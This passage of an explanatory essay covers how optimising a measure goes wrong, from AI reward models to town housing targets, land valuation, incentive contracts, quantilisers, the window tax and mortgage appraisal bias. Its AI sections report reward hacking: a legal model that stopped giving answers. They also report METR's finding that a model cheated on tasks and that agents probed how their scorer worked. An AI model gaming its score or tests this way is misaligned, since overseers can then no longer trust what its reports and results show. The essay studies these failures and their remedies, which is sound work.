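They explain this by comparing training to choosing the best of many random draws with only partial information about which is best. If the draws are normally distributed, going from 100 to 10,000 raises the best one only from about 2.5 to about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. Comparisons can identify good answers only among those they provide information about, so even perfectly accurate comparisons have sharply diminishing returns.

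The exact rule is less certain than the diminishing returns. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak scores, log M explained 99.0 per cent, and M itself explained only 57 per cent. The first two are too close to tell apart, but if log M is the right rule, the next improvement would need 150 million comparisons instead of 1.2 billion. Aouad and colleagues did not test their rule on human preferences or by training a language model with reinforcement learning. They approximated such training by giving more weight to the higher-scoring answers among those they had already generated.

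### Rewarding answers that look expert

A reward model at least contains some information about which answers people prefer. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, examined a score with no information about whether an answer was right. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The score counted citations, legal jargon and words, and a correct answer earned nothing extra. They then tested the model on 320 new questions from the same 16 tasks:

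| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a usable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Usable answers that were correct | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |

The model had mostly stopped giving answers. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an AI system raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. When the model did answer, it was right slightly more often, but this is based on only about 35 answers and could be chance.

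The training records suggest that this happened because many responses probably ran out of space before the model reached its answer. Each response could contain at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the model was instructed to put its answer at the end. But the score rewarded length up to about 308 words, which would not fit, and responses grew until they filled the available space. Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing itself. They suggest testing it again with a higher limit to find out, which would take few resources.

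Whichever explanation is right, accuracy never had the initial rise that Gao and colleagues saw. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it fell from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run. Training on a score that contains no information about the goal cannot be expected to improve performance on the goal, even at the start. The study covers one model, one training run and a score that Sahoo and Shenk designed to be poor, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often it does.

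### Which remedies have worked

Gao and colleagues found little benefit from penalising a language model for departing from its original behaviour. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty stopped the model from moving further, which engineers could also do by ending training early. They warn that other training settings might give a different result. Sahoo and Shenk used a weak penalty of this kind, and their model still stopped answering.

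Correcting one known flaw has not been enough either. Models often learn that longer answers score better, so Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length. This changed how quality varied with distance from the original model, but over-optimisation remained and may have worsened.

Combining several reward models seems to help more, because when one scores an answer too highly, the others may not. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers on this approach and on scoring uncertain answers cautiously. One of them, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), is subtitled "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

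Collecting new human ratings during training should also help, because the reward model can then learn from the unusual answers that have begun to appear. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. With a β of 0.25 and a d of 2, four rounds would add about 0.7. This is a prediction from their formula, not a measured result, and it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last.

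For the legal model, Sahoo and Shenk propose rewarding correct answers, asking for the answer first, and counting only citations that appear in a database of real cases. They have not tested these changes. They calculate that the reward for a correct answer would have to be fairly large, because a bare correct answer scored about −1.1 while the long responses late in training averaged about 1.0. If the reward were smaller than about 2, a long response without an answer would still outscore a short correct one.

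Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with deliberately unreliable labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's real preference. The peak gold score still rose with more data in much the same way, so a reward model can be useful even when many of the judgements behind it are wrong. Random mistakes partly cancel out across thousands of comparisons, but a shared bias, such as every rater preferring confident answers, would remain.

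Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same distance from where they began, although the researchers had expected the larger model to exploit the reward model sooner. The larger model gained less because it was better to start with. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are small by current standards.

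### Systems that can study their own score

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for AI systems capable of deliberately manipulating a score. The systems they studied could not do this, but more recent ones do cheat on tests.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in June 2026 that cheating made it hard to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating. Counting these attempts as successes raises the estimate and counting them as failures lowers it, but METR cannot tell under either rule whether the model could have done the tasks honestly. Comparing models by this measure therefore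 requires knowing which rule the testers used.

In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents involved in an incident that July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked.

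## Choosing the measure and how hard to push it

An AI system that studies its scorer, like a developer who studies a planning rule, may find weaknesses that the designer missed. If the designer already knows of a fault, the best response is to change the measure or stop using it for decisions where it gives the wrong result. Undiscovered faults call for less pressure, through a weaker reward, a shorter search or a score that is harder to game. It makes sense to deal with the known faults first, because reducing the pressure also gives up some of the measure's benefits.

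### Taking some decisions away from the measure

In the earlier example of a town with a line of would-be residents, net property value (total rent minus the cost of providing the homes) peaked at 100 homes, while total benefit peaked at 200. Suppose the council uses property value to choose the town's park but requires at least 180 homes. Every home after the hundredth lowers net property value, so a council trying to maximise it will build exactly 180.

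| Minimum number of homes | Homes built | Net property value | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $1.0m | $1.5m |
| 150 | 150 | $0.75m | $1.875m |
| 180 | 180 | $0.36m | $1.98m |
| 200 | 200 | $0 | $2.0m |
| 250 | 250 | −$1.25m | $1.875m |

With a minimum of 180, the town gets 99 per cent of the possible benefit, although net property value falls by 64 per cent. A council that judged the rule by net property value would conclude that it had failed badly.

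The minimum doesn't have to be exact. In this example, the loss is $50 times the square of the distance from 200 homes, so being wrong by 20 homes costs $20,000 a year and being wrong by 50 costs $125,000. The council can also estimate roughly how far off it is by comparing rents with the cost of a home. At 100 homes, the rent is $10,000 above the cost, which means the town has far too few. At 180 homes, the gap is only $2,000, so the town is close to the right number.

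These figures leave out the value of the park. Once the number of homes is fixed, the council can no longer raise property values by keeping homes scarce, so a rise is better evidence that the park is worth having. The council should settle the number of homes before it compares parks, because the right park size grows with the number of households sharing the benefit and the upkeep. With the values from the earlier park example, the right size is one hectare for 100 households and 3.24 hectares for 180. Choosing a park by property value will still give a bad result if buyers and residents want different parks.

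A limit of this kind often becomes a target itself. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of a rule that capped airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to record the hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, and crews may now work more than before. A council that sets a minimum of 180 homes should likewise expect to get 180, with some of them very small unless the rule defines what counts as a home.

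Adding a rule for every possible abuse has a drawback too. Manheim describes a school that measures the hours teachers spend in class, which discourages them from preparing lessons. The school could also require a set number of preparation hours, but teachers would then lose the freedom to decide what their pupils need. A few rules against large, known harms are easier to justify than a long list.

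### Using land value instead

Land value is a better measure than total property value of what public decisions add to a place. If an owner spends $50,000 on a kitchen and the house sells for $50,000 more, total property value rises, although the owner has only recovered the cost of the kitchen. Land value stays the same in that case, but it rises if a new tram stop makes the site worth $20,000 more.

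Using land value as the measure doesn't solve the housing problem, however. Net property value in the town example already subtracts the cost of the homes, leaving the rent of the land, which is highest with only 100 homes. Land value also leaves out what tenants gain or lose.

The practical difficulty is that people rarely sell land without the buildings on it. Goodwin-Hawkins (2026), in *A Land Value Tax for Wales?*, reviewed how researchers and tax authorities deal with this, because Wales would need a method if it decided to tax land. Even farmland usually includes the results of centuries of draining, walling and clearing stones. Different methods can give markedly different values for the same site, and nobody can check which is right. The review found 37 studies that estimated land values, and they did not settle on a single method. It recommends that Wales test five groups of methods:

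| Method | How it estimates land value | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market statistics | Uses many sales to work out how much of the price comes from location | Unreliable where few properties sell |
| Machine learning | Finds patterns in large, linked sets of data | Hard to explain, and may be less accurate in some areas |
| Formula | Applies a set rate per square metre in each zone | Responds little to local changes |
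| Professional valuation | Compares land sales, or subtracts building costs from the total | Depends on judgement and takes a lot of work |
| Experimental methods | Ask owners, residents or experts | Little tested on a large scale |

A formula is attractive for a tax because people can understand it and their bills stay stable. It would make a poor target because a good park might not change the formula's result, while a new rate per square metre would change it immediately.

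A council that only wants a town total can tolerate larger random errors on individual plots than a tax office, because these partly cancel in a total, while a tax office has to defend each owner's bill. A constant error also matters less when the council is measuring changes. If the assessor values a building at $25,000 too little, the estimate for the land is $25,000 too high both before and after the tram stop opens, so the estimated rise is still correct. To keep such errors constant, the council should settle on a valuation method before adopting the target. If it later improves the method, it should recalculate the earlier years using the new one.

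Land prices can also include what Goodwin-Hawkins calls hope value, the extra that buyers pay because they expect planning permission. This is a serious problem when the council that grants permission is also judged by land value, because it could raise prices by hinting that it will allow building, even if it never does.

*Some Thoughts On Using Auctions For Land Valuation* proposes a way to make buyers reveal the value of land. Owners would have to sell the land at a public auction and the building separately. If the new landowner didn't want the building, the seller would have to pay to remove it. This would give the landowner a bargaining advantage, so bidders would pay slightly more for the land in the hope of buying the house cheaply. In the article's example of a $120,000 house on a $280,000 plot, the house would sell for $93,000 and bids for the land would be about 1.5 per cent too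 high.

The error is so small partly because buyers know they will be at the same disadvantage when they sell, which the article assumes happens ten years later. But the calculation treats that later loss as if it happened today. Discounting it at 5 per cent a year raises the error to about 2.8 per cent. According to the article, its model also doesn't describe real bargaining very well, so neither figure is a reliable forecast.

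### Counting tenants, newcomers and neighbours

In the town example, net property value leaves out the residents' gain after paying rent. The council can't observe this gain, because it depends on how much more each resident would have paid. But it could score each new home by its market rent minus its cost, ignoring any fall in other rents that happens only because there are more homes. The 101st home would then score $9,900 instead of −$100. New homes would score above zero until the town had 200, so the council would reach the full $2.0 million without needing a minimum.

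England's housing ministry does something similar when it treats a fall in existing house prices as a transfer from owners to buyers and tenants. But it is difficult to work out why prices fell. If new flats block their neighbours' light, part of the fall is a real loss. A minimum of 180 homes avoids that calculation and gives up only $20,000 a year in the example, so a council with few analysts may prefer it. Treating the fall as a transfer also assumes that a dollar matters as much to an owner as to a tenant, unless the council uses distributional weights.

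The council can account for neighbours by measuring effects beyond its own boundary. A county that builds a levee, for example, would have to include the homes where the levee makes flooding worse. The council can also directly measure services that buyers overlook, for instance by recording classroom temperatures in June.

Such measures can be useful even when they are crude. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and sport don't affect it. Even a rough measure of time spent on art would reduce the pressure to drop the subject.

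Adding measures won't settle a disagreement about the goal, though. If some councillors want owners to become richer and others want rents to fall, a score that combines prices and rents may satisfy neither group. Manheim recommends that people with conflicting goals agree on a compromise before choosing measures, although he warns that the discussions can take too many resources for small decisions.

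### Weakening the reward

Even a good measure will miss some of a manager's work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that rewarding the work it captures can then be worse than offering no reward. In one of their examples, paying teachers according to test scores may make them work harder, but critics fear that they would teach the basic skills in the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

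Suppose a town manager is content to work 40 hours a week for a salary and doesn't mind how that time is split between raising property values and inspecting rented homes. The council can ask for 20 hours of each and get them. If it then pays a $1 bonus for the rise in property values that each hour of work produces, the manager gives up $1 for every hour spent on inspections, and so stops doing them. If the inspections are essential, the town loses more than it gains. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in a case like this is a fixed wage, even if the manager doesn't mind risk.

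In many jobs, an extra hour on one task takes less than an hour from the other, because the person also works longer. Let b₁ be the value to the town of another hour of measured work, b₂ the value of an hour of unmeasured work, and k the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. The town's net gain is

b₁ − kb₂

If b₁ is $100, b₂ is $120 and k is a half, the net gain is $40, so the council should offer $40 an hour rather than $100. If b₂ is $250, the town would lose $25 for every extra measured hour, so the council should offer no bonus. Sometimes one task makes the other easier, as when a visit to plan a park also reveals which houses need inspecting. Then k is negative, and the bonus should be more than $100.

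The bonus should be smaller still if the manager dislikes risk and the measure is noisy. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then becomes

bonus = (b₁ − kb₂) / (1 + rσ²c)

Here, r is how much the manager dislikes risk, σ² is the variance of the error in the measure, and c is how much more burdensome each extra hour is than the last. House prices depend heavily on interest rates, which town managers don't control, so σ² may be large. If rσ²c is 1, the $40 bonus falls to $20.

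Holmstrom and Milgrom use their theory to explain why strong rewards are less common than simpler models predict. Home remodelling contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial building contracts often do, perhaps because commercial clients can check the quality of the work and so prevent builders from rushing it. But Holmstrom and Milgrom note that homeowners also keep changing the design, which could also explain the difference. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't show that a fixed wage produces better homes.

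A fixed wage works in this theory only if the manager will do some useful work without a bonus. That seems reasonable for many teachers and officials, but a manager who does only what is rewarded will stop doing even the measured work if the bonus is removed.

The council may be able to avoid the problem by dividing the jobs differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give one person the easily measured tasks and a stronger reward, and give the other tasks to someone else. One official could run the parks and earn a bonus while another inspects rented homes for a salary, as long as the two jobs don't need constant coordination.

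Rules can also replace rewards. A salesperson on commission has an incentive to sell, so the employer can allow some personal business during working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect stricter limits on officials with a fixed wage, because they lack that incentive. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes moving from narrow models of pay to a broader view in which firms rely heavily on other ways of influencing what people do.

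*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties, risk and distortion. Risk is noise in the measure, such as the effect of interest rates on house prices. Distortion is the extent to which the actions that raise the measure differ from those that serve the goal.

For example, suppose each unit of work on parks adds 4 points to residents' welfare and 4 to property value, while each unit of work on refusing permits adds 3 points to property value but takes 3 from welfare. The manager's burden from each kind of work, in the same points, is half the square of the amount done. If the bonus is b for every point of property value, the manager will do 4b units of work on parks and 3b on refusing permits. Residents gain 16b from the parks and lose 9b from the refused permits, while the manager's total burden is 12.5b², which the council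 has to cover through pay.

| | Bonus per point | Residents' gain | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of work allowed, full bonus | 1 | 7 | 12.5 | −5.5 |
| Both kinds of work allowed, best bonus | 0.28 | 1.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Refusing permits forbidden, full bonus | 1 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Cutting the bonus turns a loss into a small gain, but forbidding the harmful work produces a gain about eight times as large. Removing a known fault is therefore better than weakening the reward for everything.

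Past data may not reveal such a fault. If no manager has yet raised prices by refusing permits, every rise caused by a manager will have come from better parks, and property value will seem to follow welfare perfectly. The council needs to ask which actions would raise property value, as well as how closely it has followed welfare so far.

Manheim suggests that managers attach no reward to many measures and use them only as feedback, for example to find out which staff are doing well enough to mentor those who are falling behind. This can be hard to maintain. In England, a phonics check designed to identify children who might have trouble reading soon became a way to judge teachers and schools.

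### Limiting the search

A smaller bonus makes a person try less hard to raise the score. When a council compares plans or an engineer trains an AI system, it may be easier to limit how far the search goes.

One way to push a measure less hard is to accept any result that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Manheim thinks salespeople with a fixed sales target are less likely to steal credit from colleagues or alienate customers than those who must sell as much as possible. But people who reach the target may stop trying. He suggests that some climate schemes failed partly for this reason, and that a tax on emissions would have kept giving polluters a reason to cut them.

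A threshold also gives people a strong reason to cheat when they are just below it. Suppose a manager gets $10,000 if prices rise by at least 3 per cent. With prices up 2.9 per cent, the last tenth of a percentage point is worth the whole $10,000. If the bonus instead grew steadily to $10,000 at 3 per cent and then stopped, the same tenth would be worth about $333. The manager would still have no reason to push prices up by more than 3 per cent.

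When a search proceeds in steps, as AI training does, the designer can stop it early. In the OpenAI experiment with reward models, the quality of the answers rose, peaked and then fell while the score kept rising. To find such a peak, the designer needs a held-out measure, a second measure of the same goal that isn't rewarded. A council could search for plans in batches of 20, ask a panel of residents to judge the highest-scoring plan after each batch, and stop when the panel no longer sees an improvement. The panel's opinions will also vary for reasons unrelated to the plans' quality, so the council may stop too early or too late.

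Another way to limit the search is to penalise plans that depart from normal behaviour. The council might subtract $1 million from a plan's score for every tenth of the town that it rezones. This favours familiar plans, whose effects are easier to predict, but it also favours keeping bad practices. If a town has only 60 homes because its residents dislike change, the penalty would count against a plan that allows more. The earlier results on heavy-tailed errors also showed that some penalties stay almost at zero when a plan carries a small chance of an extreme outcome.

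### Choosing at random from the best ordinary options

A quantiliser, a procedure named by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, limits that chance directly. It starts with a set of ordinary options, such as 1,000 plans of the kind the town's planners usually produce. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction q and chooses one of these at random.

If q is 10 per cent, the council chooses from 100 plans. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen, compared with 1 in 1,000 if the council had picked any plan at random. No plan can therefore become more than ten times as likely, or 1/q times in general. Let g(x) be the chance of choosing plan x in the ordinary way, p(x) its chance with the quantiliser and h(x) the harm it would do, which can't be negative. Since p(x) is never more than g(x)/q,

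Σ p(x)h(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ g(x)h(x)

The expected harm is thus at most 1/q times that of an ordinary choice. This bound holds however bad the score is, because the score determines only which plans are in the top fraction.

For example, suppose one of the 1,000 plans contains a mistake that gives it the highest score but would cost residents $10 million. As in the earlier example of selection, the other plans' true values and forecasting errors are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of $1 million.

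| Plans the council chooses from | Chance of choosing the harmful plan | Average value of the other plans in the group | Expected value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.1% | $0 | −$0.01m |
| Top 10% | 1% | $1.2m | $1.1m |
| Top 5% | 2% | $1.5m | $1.2m |
| Top 1% | 10% | $1.9m | $0.7m |
| Highest score only | 100% | – | −$10m |

The top 5 per cent does best here, but to choose that figure the council would need to know how common and how serious such mistakes are. If the harmful plan cost $100 million, choosing at random from the top 5 per cent would be worse than choosing at random from all the plans. A careful designer who isn't sure how bad the worst case could be should use a larger q and accept a smaller expected gain.

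A quantiliser protects better against rare disasters than the penalty that failed in the earlier example. In that example, a system could make an extreme reward ten million times as likely with almost no penalty. A quantiliser with q at 1 per cent could make that reward at most 100 times as likely.

The guarantee depends on how harmful the ordinary options are. If the town's usual plans cause $200,000 of harm on average, a q of 1 per cent allows average harm of up to $20 million. Developers could also fill the list with harmful plans designed to score well, so the council should draw the options from a source that nobody has adapted to the score. For an AI system, engineers might use examples of what people normally do, but they would need a model that imitates people accurately even in rare cases.

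The risk also accumulates with repeated use. A council with a 1 per cent chance of choosing a harmful plan each time would have a 63 per cent chance of choosing at least one in 100 separate choices. Splitting a single plan into parts can increase the risk much more, so the limit should apply to the whole plan. If the council chose each of ten parts separately from the top 10 per cent, a particular harmful combination could become up to ten billion times as likely.

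The proof also assumes that a plan does the same harm however the council came to choose it. This may be false if other people react to the method. Landlords who know that the council favours plans with high property values might buy homes and evict the tenants before the council decides, and a quantiliser would not limit that harm.

### Making the score harder to game

A score is easier to manipulate when people know exactly how it works. US News published the formula it used to rank American law schools, and some schools responded by cutting the number of full-time students to raise their median test scores, or by creating jobs for their own graduates. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines when it helps to hide how much each part of a score will count.

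In their model, an employee divides effort between two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer doesn't. Suppose a manager can complete 11 drain repairs or 10 pavement repairs in a week, and the council wants some of each. If the council pays $100 for every repair, the manager earns $1,100 by repairing only drains and $1,050 by dividing the week equally, so the manager repairs only drains. The council could instead announce that it will pay $200 for each repair of one type and nothing for the other, with a coin toss at the end of the week deciding which type is paid. A manager who repairs only drains then gets either $2,200 or nothing, while one who divides the week equally gets either $1,100 or $1,000. Many people would accept the slightly lower average pay to avoid the risk of earning nothing.

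Hiding the weights works only if the employee dislikes risk enough, and such an employee will want higher pay in return for the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published formula is better when the employer knows as much as the employee about which task is easier, when the employee hardly minds risk, or when the employer doesn't much need both tasks done. Hiding the weights can do better when the employee only slightly prefers one task and the measures contain little noise.

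Keeping a measure secret is harder for a council than for a private employer. Manheim argues that public authorities face a higher standard of fairness, and the law may require them to publish their methods. People also tend to work out a secret measure by seeing who gets rewarded. A measure stays secret longest when it is used once and then replaced, as with exam questions. If the officials who know the secret are also judged by the result, they have a reason to help people cheat.

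With randomisation, the council needs to hide only the final draw. It could publish five measures and draw two by lot at the end of the year. But some draws will reward less important work, and people may resent losing money by chance.

Using several measures makes gaming harder only if the same trick doesn't raise all of them. Manheim's example is a school that adds tests in more subjects, which doesn't stop pupils cheating on them. Similarly, sale prices, assessed values and land values can all rise when a council refuses permits. Adding the number of new homes as a measure would help more, because refusing permits lowers it.

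The council can also decide part of the score after seeing what people did. This lets it ignore gains from a trick nobody foresaw, and people who know this have less reason to try one. But it also gives the judges room to favour their friends or justify a decision already made. Manheim suggests publishing the full list of measures in advance, allowing the judges only to change the weights or drop a measure, and choosing judges with no stake in the result. People still have to wait longer to find out how well they did, which weakens the incentive.

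Human judgement can cover things that no formula includes, such as whether a new park is pleasant to use. But residents' ratings take time to collect, and a manager may learn to please the raters instead of doing better work.

| Choice | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Require a minimum number of homes | Raising prices by keeping homes scarce | Somebody has to set the minimum, and the council may do no more |
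| Use land value | Counting money spent on buildings as a public gain | Estimates depend on the method, and scarcity still raises them |
| Add measures for tenants, newcomers and neighbours | Gains for owners that are losses for others | The council has to decide how much each group counts |
| Weaken the reward or divide the jobs | Neglect of work that the measure misses | Less effort on the measured work, or more coordination |
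| Use a threshold or a capped bonus | Pushing the measure far beyond its useful range | Little reason to improve further |
| Stop the search early | A score that keeps rising after the goal has begun to fall | Needs a held-out measure, and may stop too soon |
| Penalise unusual options | Plans whose effects are hard to predict | Protects bad habits and may miss rare disasters |
| Use a quantiliser | Rare, very harmful options with high scores | Gives up the best options and needs a sound set of ordinary ones |
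| Hide or randomise the weights | Effort aimed only at the best-paid or easiest task | More risk for the people being judged, and less trust |
| Use measures with different weaknesses | A single trick that raises the whole score | More data to collect and check |
| Decide part of the score afterwards | Tricks that nobody foresaw | Delay, and room for favouritism |

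## Detecting manipulation and drift once the target is in use

Even a well-designed target can stop working. A manager may find a trick nobody foresaw. The link between prices and welfare may also weaken without any cheating, for example because the people buying homes have become much richer than existing residents. A council can test for both problems, and some of the tests need only records it already keeps.

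### Bunching at thresholds

If a reward or a tax changes at a certain figure, the council can count how many results fall on either side of it. England's window tax, introduced in 1696, shows what such a count can reveal. The government wanted to tax people by the value of their houses, and used the number of windows as a proxy because collectors could count them from the street. It was a poor proxy from the start. Adam Smith pointed out that a country house renting for £10 might have more windows than a London house renting for £500.

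Between 1747 and 1757, households with up to nine windows paid nothing. Those with 10 to 14 paid 6 pence for every window, those with 15 to 19 paid 9 pence, and those with 20 or more paid 12 pence. The tenth window therefore added 60 pence to the bill, because the household also had to start paying for the other nine.

Oates and Schwab (2015), in *The Window Tax*, collected tax records from these years for 496 houses, mostly in the market town of Ludlow. They found far too many houses just below each step:

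| Tax rises at | Houses two windows below | Houses one window below | Houses at the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 windows | 4.2% | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| 15 windows | 6.0% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 20 windows | 3.4% | 6.5% | 1.0% |

The pile-up moved when the tax changed. In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows, and in a sample of 170 houses from the next few years, 27.4 per cent had exactly seven, compared with 3.0 per cent in the earlier sample. The later houses were in different counties, so local building styles could explain part of the change, but they would hardly explain why only 2.9 per cent of the later houses had eight windows.

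Oates and Schwab estimated the loss by simulating how 1,000 households would choose their windows with and without the tax. About 16 per cent of them cut down to nine windows because of it. A household that bricked up its tenth window paid no tax, so it lost light and air while the government gained nothing. Economists call such a loss, beyond the tax people pay, the excess burden. Across all households it came to 13.4 per cent of the revenue, and for those just below a step it was 62 per cent of the tax they paid.

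These figures are rough, partly because nobody knows what a window cost. The simulation also includes only the value of windows to each household, and blocked windows may have harmed other people too. A doctor traced a typhus outbreak that killed 52 people in Carlisle in 1781 to a house where six poor families had blocked every window they could spare. A reviewer of the article, however, advised caution about his account.

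Bunching shows that people responded to a threshold, but not how. Some households removed windows for good, while others boarded them up until the collector had gone, which Parliament tried to stop with heavy fines in 1747. Oates and Schwab mention a case that only misreporting could explain. The French army once rejected men shorter than 1.57 metres, and its records contain too many men just below that height and too few just above it. Bunching in house prices could reflect either real changes or misreporting, since a manager who earns a bonus when prices rise by 3 per cent might hurry a useful repair or persuade the assessor to round up. The council has to examine the cases near the threshold to find out which happened.

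One town produces only one such figure a year, so this test suits a state that pays bonuses in hundreds of towns. The test also needs a threshold, because any cheating will be harder to see if the bonus grows steadily. In that case, it may help to look more closely at any value that jumps before a decision and falls back afterwards, like the liquor-store owner's one-week declaration.

### Valuations that agree too well

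Two people who value the same house independently will rarely reach exactly the same figure. If their figures often match, one of them probably knows the other's. American mortgage appraisals show this pattern. After a buyer and seller agree a price, the lender usually hires an appraiser to estimate the home's value, and bases the loan on the lower of the two figures.

*Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals* (Calem, Lambie-Hanson and colleagues, 2018) examined 1.3 million loan applications from 2013 to 2015. Only 6 per cent of appraisals were below the agreed price, and close to 30 per cent equalled it exactly.

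Some of this has an innocent explanation. Lenders routinely tell appraisers the agreed price, which is good evidence of what a home is worth, so a sensible appraiser would move towards it. But that should pull high estimates down about as often as it pulls low estimates up. Instead, 25.6 per cent of appraisals were within 1 per cent above the price, and only 0.7 per cent were within 1 per cent below it.

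Appraisers who depend on lenders for work have a reason to avoid valuing a home below its agreed price. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $200,000 and wants to borrow $180,000, or 90 per cent of the price. If the appraiser values the home at $195,000, the loan becomes 92.3 per cent of the home's value. Mortgage insurance costs more above 90 per cent, so the buyer may withdraw and the lender may lose the business.

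Calem and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at loans exactly at such a step. Appraisals fell below the price in 5 per cent of these cases, compared with 9 per cent of the others. Buyers who are short of cash may bid less, which would also make low appraisals rarer, but the researchers calculated that this effect was too small to explain the whole difference. Valuations from a statistical model, which are not subject to client pressure, showed almost no change at the steps.

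The most direct evidence comes from homes that two appraisers valued separately. In *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016) studied 8,533 homes that Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, had taken over after foreclosure. One appraiser valued each home before it had a buyer. Within six months, and with no alterations to the home, another valued it knowing the agreed price. Appraisers who didn't know the price matched it exactly in 3.0 per cent of cases, and those who knew it did so in 19.2 per cent. The informed appraisers' values were also 4.2 per cent higher on average, after adjustment for local price changes. The later journal version gives a range of 4.2 to 8.3 per cent.

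An appraiser can reach the agreed price without inventing anything. Suppose three similar homes nearby imply values of $190,000, $200,000 and $210,000, and the agreed price is $205,000. A plain average gives $200,000, but weights of 10, 30 and 60 per cent give $205,000. In *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2019) found that appraisers who knew the agreed price nearly always gave more weight to the higher values when the plain average fell below that price, but rarely did so when it was already high enough. They concluded that this weighting was the main source of the bias. They also found more bias when appraisers worked with loan officers and brokers they dealt with often.

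Some appraisers may go further and change the facts they report. Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu, in *Attribute (Mis)Reporting and Appraisal Bias*, found that appraisers reported at least one of seven attributes inconsistently for 98 per cent of properties. Much of this could be carelessness. The later version, *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias*, found a pattern that is harder to excuse: some appraisers understated the attributes of a comparison home when the agreed price of the home being valued was above a statistical model's estimate. If the comparison home seems worse than it was, its sale price implies a higher value for the home being valued.

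### What the appraisal rules changed

Before 2009, lenders could choose their appraisers directly, and some appraisers lost work after reporting a value below the agreed price. The Home Valuation Code of Conduct, which took effect in May 2009, barred lenders from influencing appraisals and made them separate their lending staff from their appraisal staff. Congress extended these rules to other home loans in 2010.

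According to Eriksen and colleagues' 2016 paper, the share of appraisals at or above the price fell from 98 per cent in 2007 to 94 per cent in 2009, but had almost returned to its pre-reform average by 2015. *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct*, by Ding and Nakamura, found that inflated valuations had become less likely and low ones more common, although valuations were still too high on average. The code reduced the pressure on appraisers but did not stop lenders from telling them the price.

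More recent figures are difficult to interpret. In the *Uniform Appraisal Dataset Aggregate Statistics* from FHFA, the federal housing finance regulator, the share of appraisals below the agreed price rose from 8.4 per cent in 2013 to 15.2 per cent in 2021. Appraisers may have become more independent, but house prices were also rising very fast in 2021, and appraisals based on earlier sales would have lagged behind them even if appraisers had not changed.

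The Appraisal Institute (2025), a trade body for appraisers, reports that Fannie Mae also let lenders skip the appraisal on more loans worth 80 to 90 per cent of the home's value early that year. The share of loans in this group with an appraisal waiver rose from about 2 per cent in February to about 17 per cent in September. Waivers avoid bias from the appraiser, but they also mean that no appraiser can spot defects such as a bad roof.

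A council can run its own version of the foreclosure study by paying a second valuer to assess a random sample of homes without knowing the first valuation, the sale price or the figure that would trigger a bonus. If the official values are consistently higher than the second valuer's, the council should find out why before it pays any bonuses.

### Comparing assessments with sale prices

Assessors already have a standard way to check their work against an independent measure. In an assessment-ratio study, they divide each home's assessed value by the price at which it later sold. For example, suppose three homes sell:

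| Sale price | Assessed value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $95,000 | 0.95 |
| $200,000 | $170,000 | 0.85 |
| $400,000 | $300,000 | 0.75 |

The mean of the three ratios is 0.85. The value-weighted ratio, which divides the total assessed value of $565,000 by total sales of $700,000, is lower, at 0.807, because the expensive home counts for more. Dividing 0.85 by 0.807 gives a price-related differential of 1.05. The differential would be 1 if the assessor had valued all three homes at the same share of their price, and a figure above 1 suggests that cheaper homes are over-assessed relative to expensive ones. The International Association of Assessing Officers has traditionally accepted values from 0.98 to 1.03, so this assessor's result is outside the accepted range.

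At a tax rate of 1 per cent of assessed value, the owner of the cheapest home pays $950, or 0.95 per cent of its price. The owner of the most expensive home pays $3,000, or 0.75 per cent. Undervaluing every home by 15 per cent would not cause this unfairness, because a higher tax rate could raise the same amount from each owner as accurate assessments would.

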